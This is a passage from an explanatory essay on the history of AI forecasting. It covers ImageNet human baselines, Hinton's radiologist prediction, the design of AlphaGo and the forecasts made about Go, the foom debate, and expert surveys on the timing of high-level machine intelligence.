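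It was less clear why shortcuts work so well. A common explanation is that they carry the error signal back through many layers without letting it fade. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that fading caused the degradation, because the signals in their plain networks had not become too small, and they left the cause for later study. They also found that adding layers did not always improve accuracy. On a benchmark of small images, a 1,202-layer network trained easily but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network, probably because the deeper network overfitted.

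Within 15 months of VGG, one change in design raised the useful depth of networks about eightfold. Someone forecasting from VGG alone in 2014 could have concluded that networks stop improving at about 20 layers. An apparent limit may therefore come from the current method rather than the task.

### How Karpathy set the human score

The 5.1% "human" error is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), he explains that GoogLeNet's 6.7% error made him wonder how well people would do. Choosing from 1,000 categories is much harder than the yes-or-no checks that had produced the labels.

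Karpathy built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of categories, each with 13 example photographs. He considered using Mechanical Turk, then paying students, before holding a labeling party for the experts in his laboratory. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but his colleagues still often missed the correct category and had error rates of up to 13% to 15%. He then practiced on 500 images himself and labeled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took roughly 25 hours.

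Karpathy got about 76 of the 1,500 images wrong, and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that a lead this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. They made different kinds of errors, and there were only 30 images that both got wrong. Karpathy confused similar species or breeds in 37% of his errors and forgot that a category existed in another 24%. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and color filters for 13%, while neither caused any of Karpathy's.

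He predicted in September 2014 that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best systems. Five months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by the four Microsoft researchers who later built ResNet, reported an error of 4.94%, lower than his own. Microsoft announced that its system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at classifying the contest's objects. But the paper warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

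The margin was also only 0.16 points, or two or three images in 1,500, while sampling error alone makes Karpathy's score uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. ResNet's 3.57% error rate was the first winning score clearly below his. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) names ResNet as the first to beat the human score. That is wrong, because an earlier model had beaten it ten months before, but it is reasonable given the sampling error.

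### Which human?

After several systems had passed his score, Karpathy added a warning to his article that "human accuracy is not a point." It depends on a person's skill and effort. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a standard for beginners, based on five people who tried Karpathy's web page without training. Depending on the standard, machines reached "human level" in 2012, in 2015 or not before the contest ended.

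| Human standard | Top-5 error | First contest winner to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| Karpathy's laboratory colleagues | up to 13–15% | 2013 |
| Second annotator, after practice on 100 images | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Karpathy, after practice on 500 images | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Several dedicated experts together (Karpathy's guess) | 3% | 2017 at the latest |
| Karpathy's optimistic limit for people | 2% | None |

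AI Impacts concludes that machines took three years to go from the untrained to the trained human level. The untrained level is uncertain because it comes from only five people, the researchers and their friends, who had no time limit and whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. Using the best of the five as the standard would give one year instead of three, and using the worst would give four. All these figures are short compared with the 14 years or more that AI Impacts counts for reaching the untrained level, but that count starts in 1998 with LeNet, which was never applied to photographs of a thousand kinds of things.

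The gap between beginners and experts was small on this task, which is useful for forecasters to know. Systems reached expert scores within a few years of matching ordinary people, but one task and five volunteers are weak evidence for a general rule.

### New images and new labels

By the late 2010s researchers had tuned their networks against the same ImageNet images for years, so the scores might have reflected a fit to those images more than skill at recognizing objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new test set. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals, had Mechanical Turk workers check them using the original instructions, and then selected 10,000.

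| Network | Correct first guesses, original images | Correct first guesses, new images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best network tested (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every network did worse on the new images than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 points for most. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which undid about five years of progress. The order of the networks barely changed, and a gain of 1 point on the old images went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. The newest networks lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been fitting their networks to the old test images.

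Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidates. Later work traced the difference to a statistical bias they had accidentally introduced when selecting images. The improvement from AlexNet to ResNet was real, but forecasters have reason to doubt the exact scores, because a small change in how images were selected moved the top-5 score by 6 points, far more than the 1.5 points between Karpathy and ResNet. Karpathy might have done worse on the new images too.

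Recht and colleagues had copied the original labeling method, so their new test set could not reveal faults in it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) looked for such faults in the original 50,000 validation images. The contest's organizers had found few labels that were plainly wrong, but many were arbitrary. A photograph of a desk might also show a monitor, a keyboard and a lamp, but only one label counted as correct. Some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", meant the same thing.

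Beyer and colleagues collected suggested labels from six networks and had five people judge each suggestion wherever the networks and the original label disagreed. About 29% of the images they relabeled showed several of the contest's categories, or one that goes by two names. They then rescored older and newer networks. A gain of 1 point under the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points under the new ones among the older half of the networks, but only 0.51 points among the newer half.

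The newer networks had partly learned the biases of the labeling process. On images labeled "desktop computer", a system that picked at random among the correct answers would match the official label 30% of the time, but one leading network matched it 71% of the time. Several networks also matched the new human judgments more often than the original labels did. Late in a benchmark's use, a rising score can therefore be weaker evidence of progress each year, even when nobody cheats. This problem affects the contest's top-5 error less.

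### Easy pictures in 2026

The Microsoft researchers' warning about everyday objects still partly applies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People averaged 90.8% on the original questions, from which the researchers made variants.

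The models did worse on a test of consistency that was not applied to the human volunteers. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. This is a severe standard, since a model that is right 99% of the time on independent tries would pass only 0.99¹⁶ = 85% of the groups.

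An AI model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common faults were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on vision. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, still passed 90% of the visual groups.

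Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that an earlier model had failed and at least three of four people had answered correctly, so the scores don't show whether people or models see better overall. But people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, while models did the reverse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

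### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Medical images looked like the natural next step after ImageNet. In October 2016, at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff, and calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. He added that "it might be ten years". Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* describes the remark as a tweet, but a video shows him saying it on stage.

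He gave two reasons, which the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* slightly paraphrases: a network can get much more experience than a radiologist, and there were already plenty of radiologists. The first reason fits the ImageNet results. Karpathy had lost points mainly on dog breeds and other fine distinctions, where he had 13 examples of each class to study and the networks had learned from more than a thousand.

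The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton's argument seemed compelling and that neither Sutton nor Bengio, who were on stage with him, objected. Andrew Ng, another leading machine learning researcher, had also warned that radiologists might be in more danger from machines than their own assistants were. Radiologists, who like the AI researchers had a stake in the outcome, forecast the opposite. A month after Hinton spoke, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the profession's annual meeting that AI would add to radiologists' work and not make them obsolete, as RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports.

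### Accuracy and jobs

Hinton's remark combined a forecast about accuracy with advice that made sense only if radiologists' jobs were about to disappear. His longer deadline passed in October 2026, so both can be judged.

The accuracy forecast has done better. Some of the best evidence comes from a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This reduced the share of cancers missed by about a quarter. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

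The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it does not show that deep learning beats radiologists, which is what Hinton predicted. The result is closer to Dreyer's forecast. Mammography screening also resembles ImageNet more than most of radiology does, because it involves one standard kind of picture and one main question. Hinton was right that networks would become very good at such tasks, but the trial does not establish whether they do better than radiologists across the whole range of scans that a radiologist reads.

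The forecast about jobs failed. Gans writes that almost ten years later, radiologists are "thriving". In 2025 radiology was among the best-paid medical specialties in the United States, and hospitals struggled to fill posts. Young doctors kept entering the field. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, The New Republic published an article by a radiology trainee who had been in college when he made the forecast.

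Better AI could in principle have reduced the need for radiologists even without replacing them. In earlier results from the Swedish trial, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. But radiologists also advise other doctors and perform image-guided procedures. If reading took half of a radiologist's time, a 44% cut would free 22% of the working day, and a 28% increase in patients would use it up. Cheaper and faster reading may itself lead doctors to order more scans.

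Hinton later conceded much of this to the New York Times. According to The Decoder, he said he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and had been right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. He now expected AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

His advice would have been risky even if the accuracy forecast had come true on time. A doctor who started specialist training in the United States in 2016 would have finished around 2021, the earlier of his two dates. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, ten years without new radiologists would shrink the profession by a third. Training too many radiologists would have wasted some doctors' years of study, but a shortage would have left patients waiting for scans, and replacements would have taken at least five years to train.

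## AlphaGo and the forecasts about Go

The ImageNet networks learned from examples that people had labeled. From 2013, DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the next year, trained convolutional networks by reinforcement learning, first on old video games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. People still cite the match as an AI milestone reached a decade before experts expected it.

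### Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on seven Atari 2600 games. Its input is the last four screen frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. It has one output for each joystick action, which estimates the total points the player will collect after taking that action. At first the program chooses all its actions at random. Later it takes the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten and a random one otherwise, because it could not discover better actions without trying them.

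Nobody supplies correct estimates to learn from. The method, called Q-learning, takes its target from the next screen:

target = points just scored + γ × (highest estimate on the next screen)

The factor γ is below 1, so later points count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate for moving left is 3.0. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen is 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, and training raises the estimate for moving left slightly toward it. Over millions of frames, these updates also raise the estimates for earlier actions that led to the point.

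Successive frames are nearly identical, which can make training unstable, so Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them. The network used the same design and settings for every game. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that a later version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half of them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a few games stayed difficult, and that no system succeeded on a set of 57 until 2020.

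A program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon this way some twenty years earlier, using a network with one hidden layer. Similar attempts in chess and Go were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore.

### Go before AlphaGo

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches, mostly by counting pieces. This approach did not work for Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead.

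From about 2005, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which let them avoid judging positions. As *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many thousands of times. If move A leads to a win in 73% of these games and move B in 54%, A is probably better. The program runs more simulations of the moves that look promising. This method brought computers to the level of strong amateurs, after which progress slowed.

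In December 2014 two groups showed that convolutional networks could supply the judgment that Go programs had lacked. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported a network that predicted 44% of experts' moves. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% with a 12-layer network, compared with 35% to 39% for strong earlier programs. Without looking ahead, the 12-layer network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a good search program running 10,000 simulations a move. Three of the four coauthors worked at DeepMind or would soon be credited on AlphaGo. The fourth, Sutskever, had helped build AlexNet, which the paper cited as a reason to try the method.

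### How AlphaGo chooses a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that combines Monte Carlo search with two main networks. The policy network takes the board as a 19-by-19 image and gives each legal move a probability. It has 13 layers and learned to predict 57% of the moves in games between strong amateurs, after training on about 30 million positions. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. This copy beat the original in over 80% of games.

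AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind first trained it on whole human games, it memorized the outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each, which nearly eliminated the overfitting.

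During a game, each simulation follows a path through the moves examined so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, it chooses at each step the move with the highest value of

Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favors moves that the network likes and the search has neglected.

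Suppose move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.40 and N = 9, which gives 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. Move B has Q = 0.05, P = 0.20 and N = 1, which gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the search tries B. At the end of the path, the value network rates the position at 0.3. A much faster, cruder policy also plays the game out from there and loses, which scores −1. AlphaGo averages the two to get −0.35. B's average result falls to −0.15 and its total to about −0.08, so the next simulation returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

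AlphaGo's search uses the policy network trained on human games, although the copy trained further through self-play plays better. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of good moves, while the copy concentrates on one.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

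In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and added shortcut connections from Microsoft's ResNet. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself. The search usually finds a better move than the network alone would suggest, so the network learns to imitate the search's choices. It also learns to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

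After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. This training took a very large amount of computing. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of starting to train. A 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about a harder achievement, winning at Go after only as many practice games as a person plays.

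Elo ratings put these programs on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three quarters of the games.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 of Google's TPU chips | 3,739 |
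| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

### What people had forecast

Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the win over Fan in *AlphaGo* and wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. The best-known forecast of that kind came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Alan Levinovitz interviewed him for a May 2014 *Wired* article, which American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) summarizes. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, Coulom said, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

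Other forecasts varied widely. The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes the most pessimistic, from a 1997 New York Times article. David Levy, a chess master who had bet on computer chess since 1968, recalls his own forecast in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. Brundage (2016) collected two much earlier dates in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

| Made | By | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
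| 1997 | New York Times article | "a hundred years", maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| After 1994 | David Levy | World champion level by 2035 "or thereabouts" | 2035 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | About ten years | 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Superhuman play in four years | 2015 |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 |
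| July 2014 | Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | "Eventually" | None |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, who had largely solved a form of poker | At most five years | 2020 at the latest |

Levy had a good record of forecasting computer chess and correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world champion in 1997. He expected Go to take longer because strong players often cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers could not extract their knowledge. AlphaGo learned from the moves themselves and needed no explanations. "Well, I was wrong," Levy wrote. Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted the date almost exactly but was wrong about the method. He thought Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant role in beating the best players, but they were one of AlphaGo's two main components.

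### How early AlphaGo was

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts on Go. The Nature paper's own references support his complaint. Silver and colleagues cite works from 2000 and 2002, and the 2014 *Wired* article with Coulom's guess, for their statement that people had thought the feat "at least a decade away". Ten years had passed since both older works well before Fan played. Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, who wrote those two works, gave no date when they discussed the subject again in 2014.

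Playing strength is a better guide. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware responsible for around half of the gain. A stone is one free move at the start, and roughly the difference between neighboring amateur ranks. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, with a four-stone head start. Extrapolating from that game at Grace's rate gives an even game in about 2017.

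The Elo ratings give later dates. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points, which puts Crazy Stone 4.3 ranks below Fan in 2015. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, as Brundage estimated, Crazy Stone was 6.8 ranks below him. Those gaps would have closed in about 2020 and 2022, so by this estimate AlphaGo beat Fan about four years early and Lee six or seven years early. That is a large jump, but less than a decade's progress, and Yamashita's extrapolation gave a date that was a year too early.

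Coulom's pessimism was defensible in May 2014, since progress had slowed and the two papers on convolutional networks did not appear until seven months later. After those papers, a forecast of ten years was much harder to defend. One or two people at Facebook added Monte Carlo search to a neural network, and their program gained two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached a rank above its rivals in January 2016, reportedly because it had begun to use neural networks.

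### Hardware and effort

Brundage also argued that AlphaGo's advance looked more sudden than it was because DeepMind had put far more resources into it than earlier programs had received. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two people or a university group had written most earlier programs. He noted that AlphaGo with a single GPU was rated only about 2,200, though that test allowed it two seconds a move instead of five.

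On these figures, AlphaGo's design added some 270 points over Crazy Stone, and the extra hardware added another 940, more than three quarters of the 1,211-point gap. The hardware's share is smaller if the hardware is added to Crazy Stone before the design changes. In Grace's data, search programs of that type gain roughly 100 points for each doubling of computing, and less as they grow stronger. Going from 32 processors to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, which would add about 520 points at most, or 43% of the gap. AlphaGo's networks let it gain much more from additional hardware than earlier programs had.

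Silver and colleagues' tests of partial versions support the same conclusion. Removing the value network lowered single-machine AlphaGo's rating from 2,890 to 2,416, and removing both main networks lowered it to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Brundage, however, overstated the networks' strength when he wrote that AlphaGo beat every earlier program even without search. The policy network alone was rated 1,517, above Pachi but below Crazy Stone.

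His broader point is more convincing. A trend produced by hobbyists and small university groups is weak evidence of what a rich company can do once it takes an interest. According to Brundage, game AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress in Go. Levy similarly acknowledged that his own forecast had left out the possibility that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might decide to work on the game.

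The day before the match with Lee, Brundage extrapolated from the relation between computing power and rating in DeepMind's tests. He found that longer thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level, and he gave it "a very good chance" because DeepMind was also improving the program. The forecast was right. He also suggested that human players occupy a narrow band of possible skill, since more hardware alone had raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. The historical evidence is more mixed. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) finds that programs took at least 30 years to go from passing human beginners to passing the best players, while the corresponding gap on ImageNet was a few years.

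### Sudden or gradual progress

AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". As Yudkowsky recalls the debate, Hanson thought progress depends on accumulated knowledge and on many specialized components that companies develop and sell to one another, so no single project should get far ahead.

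Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, and it came from one laboratory and had a simple design. Go programs had gone from never beating professionals to far surpassing them in two years, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo either, because reality was more extreme than his position.

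The ratings support his claim about speed. AlphaGo Zero in 2017 was rated 3,256 points above Crazy Stone in 2015. At 230 points per rank, that is about fourteen ranks, which would have taken fourteen years at the old rate of one rank a year. Ratings based on games between closely related programs may exaggerate the difference.

Hanson replied in the post *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. One more such tool does not show how many of them a general intelligence would need. This is a fair objection, since Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can practice against itself without limit.

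A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a program like AlphaGo could beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, on equal hardware. Within two months, DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, beat Stockfish by 64 points to 36. *truth from zero* (2017) puts the margin at only 100 Elo points and reports wide criticism of Stockfish's settings. AlphaZero also had far more computing power. Still, the result showed that the same method could learn chess to the highest level.

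DeepMind's lead over other groups was short. *Past computer-computer results*, on computer-go.info, lists two other programs, Fine Art and DeepZenGo, that were playing professionals without a handicap by 2017, and DeepZenGo won one of three games against leading players from China, Korea and Japan. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook's open version of AlphaZero. A laboratory that is a year or two ahead can win a famous match, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires much more.

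Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual progress in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His argument depends on many groups competing for something valuable. Go before 2015 did not meet that condition, so a jump in Go is weak evidence about fields where companies already spend billions.

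In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that investors are not good enough at recognizing important technology to smooth out its progress. The two found one question on which their views led to different odds, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Google's Gemini and an OpenAI model did it in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is modest evidence from a single event that both considered unlikely.

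Later systems partly support each side. General models handle many fields with one broad design, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But they acquire most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, so accumulated human knowledge matters far more for them than it did for AlphaGo Zero. Another commenter anticipated this in 2017, observing that most of what anyone knows comes from other people.

### Whether a milestone can serve as an alarm

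Eight days before his post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people alone in the room reported it, but most groups of three did not, because each person saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no AI result would do the same for general AI. Researchers would keep disagreeing about how near it was until very late, and those who waited for an agreed signal would never get one.

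The argument is hard to refute, because any milestone that fails to produce agreement counts as evidence for it. ChatGPT's release in 2022 is a partial counterexample. It led governments to take up AI risk within months, though people still disagreed about how close general AI was.

In hindsight, AlphaGo looks more like a warning. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) marked the match's tenth anniversary by calling it the start of the modern era in AI, "a decade before many experts thought possible". He singled out move 37 of the second game, which commentators first took for a mistake, and traced AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, the theorem prover AlphaProof and Gemini back to it. The link to AlphaProof is direct, since AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's methods of learning and search. AlphaFold 2 used no tree search or self-play and learned mainly from protein structures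 that laboratories had already worked out, so it benefited mostly from the confidence and experience DeepMind had gained with AlphaGo.

In the same article, Lee Sedol calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that sent humanity a clear signal. Hassabis says more than 200 million people watched the match. Brundage expected AlphaGo to win, and shortly before the match he advised his readers to be slightly less impressed.

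## Expert surveys from 2012 onward

Brundage found no rigorous poll of experts about Go, but several groups have asked AI researchers when machines will match people at everything. For ten years, the dates researchers gave hardly got earlier as the milestones arrived. Then, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the best-known of these dates became 13 years earlier.

### A survey taken as AlexNet appeared

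The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, starting a month after AlexNet's win. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people polled replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more loosely than most later surveys, as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

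| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 comes largely from people at conferences about general AI, who supplied 42% of the replies. The two groups from the wider AI profession gave a median of 2050. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075, although one in six thought the probability would never reach 90%.

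People who think the question is misguided may not answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied but got only three more answers, too few to settle whether the majority who did not reply expected later dates. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those voting had said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% had said "never". That audience was different and was asked about a harder task, so the difference between the two polls is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

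AlexNet does not seem to have influenced experts much by the time Müller and Bostrom surveyed them. When asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with several choices allowed, 48% of respondents picked cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets.

### How the 2016 survey combined its answers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. Those who replied had shorter careers than those who did not (8.6 years versus 11.1) and fewer citations.

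The team used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and turned the answers into one date in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Some named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, rising from 0 to 100%, to each person's three points.
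3. They averaged the heights of all the curves in each future year.
4. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

The result was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. The 2061 date may not be any respondent's own estimate. If three people put the chance of HLMI by then at 95%, 45% and 10%, the average is 50%, even though they disagree widely. The fitted curves also assume that HLMI will arrive eventually, which some respondents may not believe. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgment calls. These seem to have little effect on the 50% date, since a later team that combined the same answers differently got 2058.

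Respondents' forecasts differed widely by where they had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's forecast.

### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 122 years, or 2138, 77 years later than for HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

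The gap appeared again in the surveys of 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers several possible explanations. The occupations group first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named another that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would actually replace workers, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible.

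In an even odder result from 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to last another 109. For those educated in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Probably few respondents had worked out a view of the whole subject before they received the questionnaire.

A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years. For those asked to give a probability for each year, the figure was 34 years. Grace and colleagues weight the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

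These effects are a good reason to distrust any single date, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons over time, because the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used the same wordings in the same way. Even if a question always produced dates 20 years too late, a change in those dates could still show that people's expectations had moved.

### From 2061 to 2047

Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reused Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and considered whether deep learning's recent successes had brought it closer. Walsh, an AI researcher, noted that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts, and he expected a broader group to be more cautious. His survey's median forecasts, as quoted by Grace and colleagues, were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Both are more than ten years later than the dates given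 by the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, despite four more years of deep learning.

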